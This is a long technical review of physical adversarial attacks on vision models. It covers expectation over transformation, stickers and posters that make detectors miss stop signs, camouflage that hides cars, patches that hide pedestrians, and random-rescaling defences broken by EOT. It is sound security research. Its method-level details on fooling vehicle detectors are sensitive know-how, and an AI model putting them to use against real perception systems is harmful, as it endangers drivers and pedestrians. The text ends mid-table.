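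The target label was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. When the classifier gave neither the target nor the correct label, its answer was often close to the target. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster", and the baseball was sometimes labeled "coffee". If the attacker only wants the object misclassified, any wrong label counts as a success, and the attack succeeded in 98 photographs of the turtle and 90 of the baseball.

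Lu and colleagues had left open whether perturbations that survive changes of viewpoint exist outside a simulation. Two printed objects are enough to prove that they do, but too few to show how often the method works on printed objects. The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, so the paper does not call the viewpoints random. The 82% is a share of those photographs and does not predict what a camera on a fixed path would record.

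### Every angle, but nearly one distance

According to the paper's appendix, flat images could rotate by up to 22.5 degrees either way and scale by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4. Solid objects could rotate to any angle, but the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units away.

The ratio between the largest and smallest distance matters because it determines how much the object's size in the picture changes. The table compares these ratios with that of a car whose camera first picks up a sign at 60 m and which then drives up to 6 m from it.

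| Range | Largest ÷ smallest | Same ratio for a car starting at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance 2.5–3.0 (solid objects, 2018) | 1.2 | 60 m to 50 m |
| Scale 0.9–1.4 (flat images, 2018) | 1.56 | 60 m to 39 m |
| The car's whole approach | 10 | 60 m to 6 m |

The turtle is therefore evidence that a perturbation can survive changes of angle at a nearly fixed distance. The photographs may have covered a wider range of distances than the simulation did, but the published totals do not separate near shots from far ones. The detail the camera records also changes greatly as a car approaches a sign. With the camera from the earlier example, a 75 cm sign is 125 pixels wide at 6 m but only about 12 pixels wide at 60 m, where the model receives the attacker's whole pattern as fewer than 500 colour values.

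An attacker using EOT can sample the whole approach, but he has to choose how often each distance occurs. Sampling evenly between 6 m and 60 m matches the frames that a car records at constant speed. More than half of those samples lie beyond 30 m, where the sign is less than 25 pixels wide, and only 7% lie within 10 m. If the car makes its decision in the last 10 m, most of the optimisation goes into frames that matter less. The attacker may not know where the car makes its decision, but if he does, he can sample near distances more often.

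### Why a wider range needs a more visible change

Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation, which follows partly from logic. A perturbation that works in every view of a wide range also works in every view of any narrower range inside it, so the smallest perturbation that works for the wide range cannot be smaller than the smallest one that works for the narrow range.

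The weighted-sum approximation, in which the score changes by about *w*·*δ*, helps to explain the rest. In a view *t*, tracing the weights *w* back to the object gives a list *vₜ* = *Mₜ*ᵀ*wₜ*. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the largest average shift he can get from one perturbation is

$$\epsilon\,\left\|\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[v_t]\right\|_1\ \le\ \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\|v_t\|_1\right]$$

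The right-hand side is what the attacker would get if he could make a separate perturbation for every view. The two sides are equal only if each part of the object pushes the score in the same direction from every view.

Suppose that brightening one spot on the object by one unit raises the score by 3 in one view and lowers it by 2 in another. With a separate perturbation of size ε for each view, the attacker could brighten the spot in the first and darken it in the second, gaining 3ε and 2ε, or 2.5ε on average. A single perturbation that brightens the spot by ε gains 3ε in the first view but loses 2ε in the second, for an average gain of 0.5ε. The change would have to be five times as large to match the 2.5ε average.

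Fine patterns lose the most from this averaging. Over a range of small shifts, each spot on the object takes on the weights of many neighbouring pixels in turn, and if those weights alternate between positive and negative, they cancel. The weights survive in broader areas where they keep the same sign. A perturbation that has to survive many views therefore tends to be stronger and coarser, which makes it easier for people to notice. The approximation becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, because the weights change, so the inequality explains this tendency better than it predicts the perturbation's size.

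In the published measurements, the mean change per pixel in LAB color space was about a hundred times larger for the solid objects than for the flat images. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of picture and different values of λ. Athalye and colleagues describe many of their examples as imperceptible. Others have noticeable perturbations, but a person can still tell what the object is.

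They also say that EOT fails altogether if the limit on the change is too tight or the range of transformations is too wide. Their extreme example of the second is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no perturbation could survive.

The trade-off also appears in later work on less conspicuous patterns. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) describes camouflage that hides an object from detectors. When the researchers constrained the camouflage to look more natural, it still worked overall but became somewhat less effective from certain angles.

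### A good average can hide a bad view

Suppose an object has an adversariality of 95% over a full circle of directions. The failures could be scattered single views, or all lie within one arc of 18 degrees. In the second case, a classifier whose camera stays inside the arc never outputs the attacker's label. The location of the failures matters for a moving car because its camera takes each frame from nearly the same place as the last, not from a random direction.

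EOT's objective can rank a perturbation that fails in one view above one that works in every view. For example, with ten views and two possible textures, the first texture might give the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.01 in the tenth. The second might give it 0.6 in all ten, which is enough to make it the top label every time. The average log-probability is −0.47 for the first texture and −0.51 for the second, so EOT selects the first. The logarithm penalises the 0.01 heavily, but the first texture's higher probabilities in the other nine views more than make up for it.

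Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found gaps of this kind in three published attacks that use EOT to design camouflage that hides a car from detectors. All three failed from similar directions. They attribute this to the car's shape and the parts the camouflage leaves bare, which make the car easy to recognise from some sides whatever the pattern. When views are sampled uniformly, the easier ones dominate the early optimisation steps, and the texture settles before it works on the harder ones.

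Their remedy is to sample the hard views more often. They divide the range of camera directions, distances and lighting conditions into bins, and keep a running score *sᵢ* for each bin that stays high if the detector keeps finding the car there. At each step, the probability of drawing bin *i* is

$$P(c_i)=\frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how strongly the sampling favours hard bins. They measured the effect by average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cars or reports false ones. Across six detectors in simulation, AP was 0.613 for the unaltered car, 0.097 with their camouflage but without this sampling, and 0.068 with it. This is the closest comparison with plain EOT, because only the choice of views differs.

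Lou and colleagues show that such sampling follows the gradient of a smooth upper bound on the worst view's loss, but that bound seems loose with their settings. They set τ to 1, and if a bin's score is the detector's confidence in a single picture, it lies between 0 and 1. The hardest bin is then sampled at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest, which shifts the average towards the hard views without really optimising for the worst one. Their plots of loss against camera angle show lower peaks, but the main results are still averages.

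Another approach changes how the gradients from different views combine. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that similar views produce redundant gradients, while very different views can produce gradients that cancel. Its method prioritizes gradients by their loss and removes the overlap between them. In the comparison by Lou and colleagues, this camouflage lowered the average AP to 0.179 in simulation. On a model car they photographed, the AP was 0.562, compared with 0.913 for the unaltered car. The camouflage's weaker effect in the photographs suggests that choosing and weighting views cannot make up for an inaccurate simulation.

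### Sampling views from a reconstructed scene

EOT optimises for the pictures its simulation produces, so any error in the simulation carries over into the perturbation. Yuan and Zhang measured how large this error can be for patches they had designed with EOT. They predicted each patch's success by warping it as a flat picture and pasting it onto the scene, as simple versions of EOT do. Within one metre and at more than 45 degrees to the side, this method predicted a success rate of 60%, but the printed patches achieved 0.2%. When they placed the patches inside a 3D reconstruction of the scene instead, the prediction was 0%. The reconstruction was less accurate further away. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, it predicted 42%, while the printed patches achieved 25%.

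Most reconstructions of this kind use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Software fits the blobs to photographs of the scene and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. The rendering is differentiable, so an attacker can use it to run EOT.

Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025) built an early attack of this type in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, but the follow-up by Lou and colleagues identified a flaw in it. Standard splatting lets each blob change colour with the viewing direction, which helps reproduce reflections. During an attack, however, this lets the optimiser give the car a different pattern for each viewpoint, which cannot be printed. The follow-up separates the surface's colour from the light falling on it, so that all views share one texture. Removing this separation raised the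 average AP from 0.068 to 0.126, weakening the attack more than removing the hard-view sampling did.

Rendering made a similar difference in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*. In real photographs, the detector YOLOv3 had an accuracy of 1.1% on camouflage optimised with two renderers together, and 78.4% on a version made without that combination.

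Even the better simulations leave a gap between simulated and physical results. Lou and colleagues designed their camouflage against YOLOv3, and it reduced that detector's AP to 0.023 in simulation but only to 0.284 on a 1:24 model car. The best rival method reduced it to 0.328 on the model car. The simulated distances ran from 5 to 20 m, a ratio of four. The model was photographed from 20 to 50 cm, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 m for a full-sized car. That ratio of 2.5 is wider than the 1.2 of the turtle simulation, but much narrower than the tenfold approach from 60 m to 6 m.

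In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) show most clearly how much each additional view contributes. They projected a faint pattern onto an object and reconstructed the scene from 18 camera positions. They then optimised the pattern for 1, 5, 9, 12 or 18 of these views and tested it with a real camera from 20 new positions, on three scenes and three classifiers.

| Views in the optimisation | Any wrong label | Attacker's label |
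|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

*Success of projected patterns from new camera positions.*

The attacker's-label column is more reliable than the any-wrong-label column. Classifiers sometimes label an unaltered object differently from one view to the next, so the any-wrong-label column may include errors that would have happened without the projector. The extra views made the perturbation only slightly more visible. For targeted attacks, the mean colour difference rose from 1.39 to 1.59 on a scale designed to match human perception.

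The patterns were optimised on these 18 fixed views, but they also worked from other positions. This may be partly because the new positions were never far from the old ones. In the one scene for which Han and colleagues list the test positions, the camera moved through more than 100 degrees from side to side but stayed between 0.63 and 0.75 m away. That is a distance ratio of about 1.2, the same as in the turtle simulation eight years earlier. The optimisation also ran for only 30 steps, which left less opportunity to fit the particular views.

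Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, consider EOT with differentiable rendering a "relatively mature" answer to changes of viewpoint, distance and lighting, and see transfer to unknown models as the main remaining obstacle. The claim about transfer has good support. The camouflage of Lou and colleagues nearly eliminated detections by YOLOv3 in simulation, but it lowered the AP of two large detectors not used in its design only from 0.90 to 0.74 and from 0.94 to 0.67. The claim about EOT's maturity holds better for angle than for distance, since neither the turtle nor its successors had to work over anything close to a tenfold change in distance.

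## Does fooling a classifier on a cropped sign mean fooling a detector?

The tests of the turtle and the camouflage that followed it covered a narrow range of distances. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested a much wider range, photographing altered stop signs from 5 to 40 feet away and then filming them from a moving car. Black and white stickers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign in 100% of the laboratory photographs and 84.8% of the sampled video frames. However, the researchers had cropped each image to the sign before giving it to the classifier. A car's software has to find the sign itself, so critics soon asked whether the result applied to cars.

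### Robust Physical Perturbations

The method behind the stickers, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), resembles expectation over transformation in averaging the attack's loss over many views. The main difference is where the views come from. Athalye and colleagues generated all of theirs in software. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and then used software to vary the cropping, brightness and geometry. They argue that synthetic transformations alone may miss physical effects. The full objective is

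$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\ \lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\left[J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\right]$$

Here δ is the pattern, *xᵢ* is one picture from the mixed set *X*ⱽ, and *Tᵢ* moves and turns the pattern to match the sign's pose in that picture. The loss *J* is small when the classifier *f* gives the attacker's label *y*\*. The first term keeps the pattern small.

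The mask *Mₓ* is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to parts of the sign. To choose those parts, the researchers first optimised a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing only a few places. The changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then placed a mask shaped to look like graffiti over those areas and optimised the pattern again.

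The remaining term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

The penalty for each colour in the pattern is the product of that colour's distances to every printable colour. If the colour matches a printable one exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the penalty is zero.

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 American signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN classifies German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and was 95.7% accurate. The laboratory test used 15 camera positions, with angles of up to 60 degrees at 5 feet but only head-on views beyond 20 feet. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by test, they started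 filming about 250 feet away, drove at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

*Share of pictures in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit.*

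The stickers' 100% success rate comes from only 15 photographs, and some were close calls. In one, taken from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. The graffiti-style stickers failed five times, always from within 10 feet, so greater distance did not seem to weaken the attack.

### The cropping objection

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues offered an explanation for that. Both classifiers take images of 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping a photograph tightly around the sign and resizing the crop to those dimensions makes the sign fill the image, however far away the camera was.

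The camera from the earlier examples would record a 75 cm sign about 490 pixels wide from 5 feet and 61 pixels wide from 40 feet. Resizing shrinks both crops to 32 pixels, so the classifier would receive nearly the same picture from either end of the range. The sign would cover fewer than 32 pixels and start to lose detail only beyond about 23 m. Cropping also undoes much of the effect of angle, because resizing a tight crop to a square stretches a slanted sign back to its full width. Lu and colleagues concluded that the test had not shown that the stickers still work when distance or slant changes.

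They then ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's photographs and videos. Faster R-CNN uses one network to propose regions that might contain an object and a second to label each region and adjust its box. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones, although YOLO lost small signs sooner. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

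This comparison changed two things at once. The detectors received uncropped pictures, and they were different models from the ones the stickers were designed to fool. The stickers were therefore a transfer attack against YOLO, and they might have failed even on a cropped sign.

Eykholt and colleagues later tested the effect of cropping alone. They confirmed that they had controlled every crop by hand to match the clean pictures used in the optimisation. When they replaced these crops with semi-random ones that still contained most of the sign, the abstract-art stickers produced the attacker's label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100% respectively. Loose cropping therefore weakened the attack but did not defeat it, which suggests that the change of model helped the detectors recognise the signs more than the lack of cropping did.

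### Why a detector is a different target

Lu and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, and gave several reasons why making one might be hard, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

The most important is that detectors place their boxes imprecisely. Researchers score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A common standard accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. If a box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction *s* of its width, then

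$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

which equals 0.5 when *s* is one third. A box can thus miss the sign by a third of its width and still count as correct. On a 32-pixel crop that would be a shift of about 11 pixels, and a shift of one pixel had been enough to undo most of the minimal perturbations on handwritten digits. Boxes also vary in size, so an adversarial pattern has to work at many positions and scales inside the box as well as at many camera positions.

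A detector can also use a sign's surroundings, which a tight crop removes. YOLO bases its prediction for each box on features that extend beyond the box, so a pole or a street corner may help it recognise a sign whose surface is misleading.

The attacker also has many boxes to suppress. The version of YOLO that researchers attacked in 2018 predicts five boxes for each of 361 grid cells, or 1,805 in all.

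Lu and colleagues added that a 32-by-32 picture is easier to attack because a few altered pixels make up a large share of it. This argument is weaker, because a distant sign also covers few pixels in a detector's input.

They also found the sticker result odd on general grounds. If adversarial images are rare, one sign should be unlikely to fool a network from two angles and a range of distances, so the crop seemed the simplest explanation. But this consistency does not have to arise by chance, because an optimiser that averages over views searches for the unusual patterns that work in all of them. The turtle was produced by such a search.

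### The first patterns that fooled a detector

Two months later, three of the four critics did what they had said nobody had done. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to optimise a pattern, five to decide when to stop and five for the final test. In every frame, they marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that software could fit one shared pattern onto all the signs. They then minimised

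$$\Phi(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{b}\ \phi_s(b)$$

where 𝒯 is the pattern, *N* is the number of frames, and φₛ(*b*) is the score that Faster R-CNN gives to "stop sign" in box *b* of frame *i*. Taking the maximum makes the optimiser work on whichever box is currently most likely to reveal the sign. Like RP2, the method relies on real pictures, but it leaves the detector to find its own boxes.

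They made three patterns. The first had no limit on its size. The second had a penalty for departing from a normal stop sign. The third had the same penalty but many more optimisation steps, and looked the most extreme. They inserted each pattern into the videos digitally, then printed it, stuck it onto a real sign and drove past.

| Pattern | Detected when inserted digitally | Detected when printed | Real sign nearby |
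|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

*Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the stop sign.*

All three patterns worked when applied digitally. Faster R-CNN detected none of the 25 signs with the first pattern in the test videos, which were not used in the optimisation. When the patterns were printed, it detected signs with the first pattern slightly more often than the real sign, and signs with the second only slightly less often. Only the third printed pattern had a clear effect.

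These comparisons probably understate the patterns' effect. The altered signs were 30 inches wide, but the real sign next to them was 20 inches wide and therefore harder to detect from far away. With a control of equal size, the first two patterns might have shown some effect.

The third pattern's effect also depended heavily on distance. Adding up the published counts for each distance gives the following:

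| Distance | Third pattern, printed | Real sign nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

An approaching car would therefore have missed the sign at first and usually found it at the end. The background also affected detection. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign in 17% of frames and the real one in 92%. Against the sky, the figures were 49% and 62%. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the trees may have helped hide the sign, in which case part of the effect was ordinary camouflage.

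Halving the resolution and restoring it had undone their single-image attacks, but it made little difference here. Faster R-CNN found the third printed sign in 78 frames before this treatment and 72 after. When they confined the pattern to a sticker-sized area, it fooled the detector only occasionally, and only from far away, even with extremely large changes. YOLO found the third printed sign in 105 of the 209 frames, but without a count for the real sign, this is weak evidence about whether the attack transferred.

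### ShapeShifter

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) developed a more convincing attack in *ShapeShifter* by applying expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. At each step, they placed the sign on a random background at a random position, size and rotation. They then ran the detector's first stage to get its proposed regions, and adjusted the sign so that the second stage would give the attacker's label in all of them. The detector discards overlapping regions in a way that has no gradient, so they held the surviving regions fixed during each step. Their method addresses the objection about imprecise boxes because they optimised the sign on the detector's own boxes, including badly placed ones.

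Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters alone, so that people could still read it. They designed one sign to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything other than a stop sign, and made a strong and a fainter version of each. In photographs taken from 15 indoor positions, the detector labelled the strong "person" sign as a person 87% of the time and the faint one 13% of the time. All three strong signs failed from 5 feet away at 60 degrees to the side. They attributed this to their simulation, which did not include the distortion caused by a slanted view.

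For the drive-by test, they set up an altered sign and a real one side by side in a car park and drove towards the signs from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Strong sign | Frames | Read as a stop sign | Attacker's label | Nothing, or another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
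| Anything but a stop sign | 367 | 0 | – | 367 |

Across the three drives, the detector recognised an altered sign in one frame out of 1,217. The frames were uncropped and covered a much wider range of distances than the turtle simulation or the rendered camouflage tests. The real sign alongside also rules out bad light or low resolution as the main cause. But there was only one reported drive per sign, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the 1,217 frames are much weaker evidence than 1,217 separate photographs would be.

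The indoor and outdoor results also differ for the sign designed to be mistaken for any other object. Indoors, it fooled the detector in only 73% of the photographs, and from 25 feet the detector recognised it with a confidence of 0.91. Outdoors, the detector never recognised the same design. Lighting or the camera may account for the difference, but the experiment did not test either separately.

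Keeping the detector from recognizing the stop sign was easier than making it report a chosen object. The detector reported the intended label in only 47% of frames for "person" and 36% for "sports ball". The attack also transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues showed the 15 indoor photographs of each strong sign to seven other detectors trained on the same dataset. Six found a stop sign in every photograph of the "anything else" design. The "person" design transferred better, but four detectors still found a stop sign in at least 11 of its 15 photographs.

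### Stickers against YOLO

The RP2 group also went on to attack a detector, YOLO v2, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any of its boxes. In their first attempts, the pattern stopped working whenever the sign moved from its original place in the picture, which supports the argument that position is a real obstacle for the attacker. They overcame it by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation.

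They also replaced RP2's limit on the pattern's size with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The old limit had produced speckled patterns that failed at a distance. The new penalty produced smoother patterns that worked from further away, as one would expect if the camera loses fine detail first.

They tried a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming each from a starting distance of 30 feet until the sign left the frame. They then ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the optimisation.

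| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

*Frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.*

These tests are weaker evidence than the ShapeShifter drives because the published results include no baseline with an unaltered sign. Some of the misses might have happened without the stickers, especially with Faster R-CNN, which reported an object only at 80% confidence or higher. Chen and colleagues set that threshold at 30%. The stickers also worked badly when part of the sign was out of the picture, because a sticker could be cut off too.

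A hiding attack makes a system miss a real object. Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, which makes the system report an object that is not there. They put several copies of a printed patch on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary.

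### How current detectors fare

Newer detectors are not reliably safer than those available in 2018. The attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) hid signs from YOLOv8 in all ten attempts at 7 m, and about 95% of the time on average in further physical tests. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) tested an attack on stop signs in rendered 3D scenes, counting only views in which the detector found the clean sign. The attack succeeded in 48% of those views against YOLOv3, 63% against the newer YOLOv11, and 84% against Faster R-CNN.

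*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a new test of ShapeShifter, an older method. Researchers used it to print a new sign, then drove towards the sign from 50 m in a car with its own perception hardware. The sign fooled the car's detector at 25 m and 20 m. A second model in the car, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign because the pattern had been optimised only against the detector.

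*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used a driving simulator to compare stop signs from several of the 2017 and 2018 attacks. All of them lowered the detection score, and a design labelled "Lu version-2" lowered it the most. If this is the second pattern from December 2017, it ranked first in simulation but hardly worked when printed, which is a reason to be careful with simulated rankings.

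Printing still weakens many attacks. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* tested two kinds of digitally designed patch. As image files, the patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but once printed, they lowered it only to 0.88. Faster R-CNN's average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with the image files and to 0.93 with the printed patches.

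Printed patches also still weaken with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision recovered from 60% close to the patch to 85% at 9 m. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a 24 cm patch worn by a person worked best from only 1 to 1.5 m away.

A patch with a short range can still be dangerous. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers drove a car towards a pedestrian with an A4 patch on his chest. The small detector YOLO v4-tiny missed him continuously from 4 m until the car reached him, although it detected him with a confidence above 0.9 when he held blank paper. The failure lasted more than two seconds, so the car was moving at less than 2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. At 50 km/h, it would cover 4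 m in about 0.3 seconds.

### Transfer between detectors

Results on transfer between detectors vary more than any others. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch designed on YOLOv5 hid pedestrians from YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, but patches designed on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%. Patches designed on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, worked on YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while patches designed on YOLO models worked on D-DETR in 16% to 62%. *AdvSerial* concludes that patches mostly exploit weaknesses particular to one family of detectors.

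Other attacks transfer more easily. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to restyle stop signs and tested the physical signs on several detectors. The attack's average success rate on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN was 95%. This result is hard to compare with the previous one because that attack adds a patch to a person instead of restyling a sign.

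An attacker can also design a patch using several detectors at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested the patch on a third detector, SSD. On a standard set of photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 32% with the patch, 57% with a plain grey patch and 52% with a white one, so the drop comes from the pattern and not just from covering part of the object. This test was digital. For the printed patch, they claim high success rates but show only example pictures.

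An attacker who can query the target model and see its scores does not need transfer from another model. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) used such queries to suppress detections by YOLOv5 in 78% of cases and by Faster R-CNN in 90%. So far, this attack has been tested physically only in a pilot.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) provides the most direct modern test of the 2017 question. It tested five detectors on patches designed to fool classifiers, and mean average precision fell by only 3 to 4.4 points. For YOLOv11, it fell from 45.7 to 41.5. Adding image noise lowered it much further, to 25.5, but noise harms detectors by itself, so only the first drop can be attributed to the patch. Even that drop may be partly due to the patch covering part of the image.

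### What was left of the objection

ShapeShifter showed that a physical pattern can fool a detector across a wide range of views, refuting the claim that no such pattern could be demonstrated. Imprecise boxes and changing backgrounds make the attack harder and the patterns more visible, but they do not prevent it, because an attacker can sample them as further transformations, like distance or rotation.

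The methodological part of the objection still holds. A sign that fools a classifier on cropped images may have almost no effect on a detector, and the 2026 result with classifier patches supports this. A tight crop also removes most of the change in scale and slant that a test of distance and angle is meant to measure. Researchers still test this way. *The Outline of Deception* photographed A4 prints of altered signs from 0.5 to 1.5 m and at angles of up to 15 degrees, then cropped the photographs before passing them to classifiers. The attack succeeded in 78% of cases on the model it was designed for, but that model did not have to find the sign in the scene.

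Small stickers are the least settled case. They were the most worrying part of the original result because anyone can put them on a sign without replacing it. The strong 2018 evidence that detectors can be fooled, which used a real sign as a control, comes from altering nearly the whole red surface. Lu and colleagues could not get sticker-sized patterns to work, and the stickers that did fool YOLO were tested without a real sign as a control.

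## Does randomly rescaling the input protect a classifier?

A zoom of 1.002 was enough to restore the correct label to Athalye's tabby cat image, so a defender could rescale every picture by a random amount before passing it to the model. A perturbation computed for one exact grid of pixels would then usually fall on a different grid. Rescaling takes little computation and can work without retraining the model. Three research groups developed versions of this defence between 2017 and 2019, and all three reported large gains in robustness.

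Athalye's July 2017 post gave reason to doubt defenses based on random rescaling even before the first of them appeared. It had presented expectation over transformation (EOT) as an attack on many randomly rescaling classifiers at once, and a classifier with a random rescaling step in front of it is such a collection.

### Random resizing and other input transformations

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie and colleagues resize each 299-pixel picture to a random width of 299 to 330 pixels. They then place it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame and fill the rest with zeros. A picture *r* pixels wide fits into the frame in (332 − *r*)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

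$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=12{,}528$$

They tested this defence on Inception v3 against three attackers with different knowledge of it. The first did not know about the defence, the second optimised for a single pattern, and the third optimised for 21 fixed patterns at once.

| Attack | Defence unknown | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign, ε = 10 of 255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
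| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

*Accuracy of Inception v3 behind random resizing and padding, on images that it labels correctly without an attack or a defence.*

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are iterative attacks that look for a small perturbation, and without the defence they reduced accuracy to zero. With it, they had almost no effect until the attacker optimised for several patterns, and even then most pictures kept their correct labels. But optimising for 21 patterns, less than 0.2% of the total, was enough for the Carlini–Wagner attack to cut accuracy by about a third. The obvious next test was to use more patterns. Xie and colleagues ruled out an attack on all 12,528 as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge anyway.

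Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, cite the Illinois stop-sign paper as evidence that rescaling can partly remove a perturbation. They tried five transformations. One takes 30 random crops, each 90 pixels wide, from a 224-pixel picture, enlarges them to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels both remove fine variations in pixel values. Total variance minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the ten closest matches for each patch.

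When Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures transformed in the same way, the cropping defence kept 41% to 50% accuracy under four attacks, compared with 65% on clean pictures. The attacker had the trained network but did not know about the transformation. They argued that randomness would also hinder an attacker who did know, because he would need one perturbation that works on every random version of the picture. EOT searches for such a perturbation.

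### Testing the defences with EOT

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences, including these two, from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that deprive the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial images. Random resizing does this because the gradient changes too much from one random draw to the next for a single draw to be useful. They therefore used EOT to average the gradient over many draws.

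Some of the other transformations have no useful gradient. Reducing the number of brightness levels, for example, rounds each pixel value, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. For these steps, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation on the picture but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the transformation as if it left the picture unchanged.

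| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after re-testing | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
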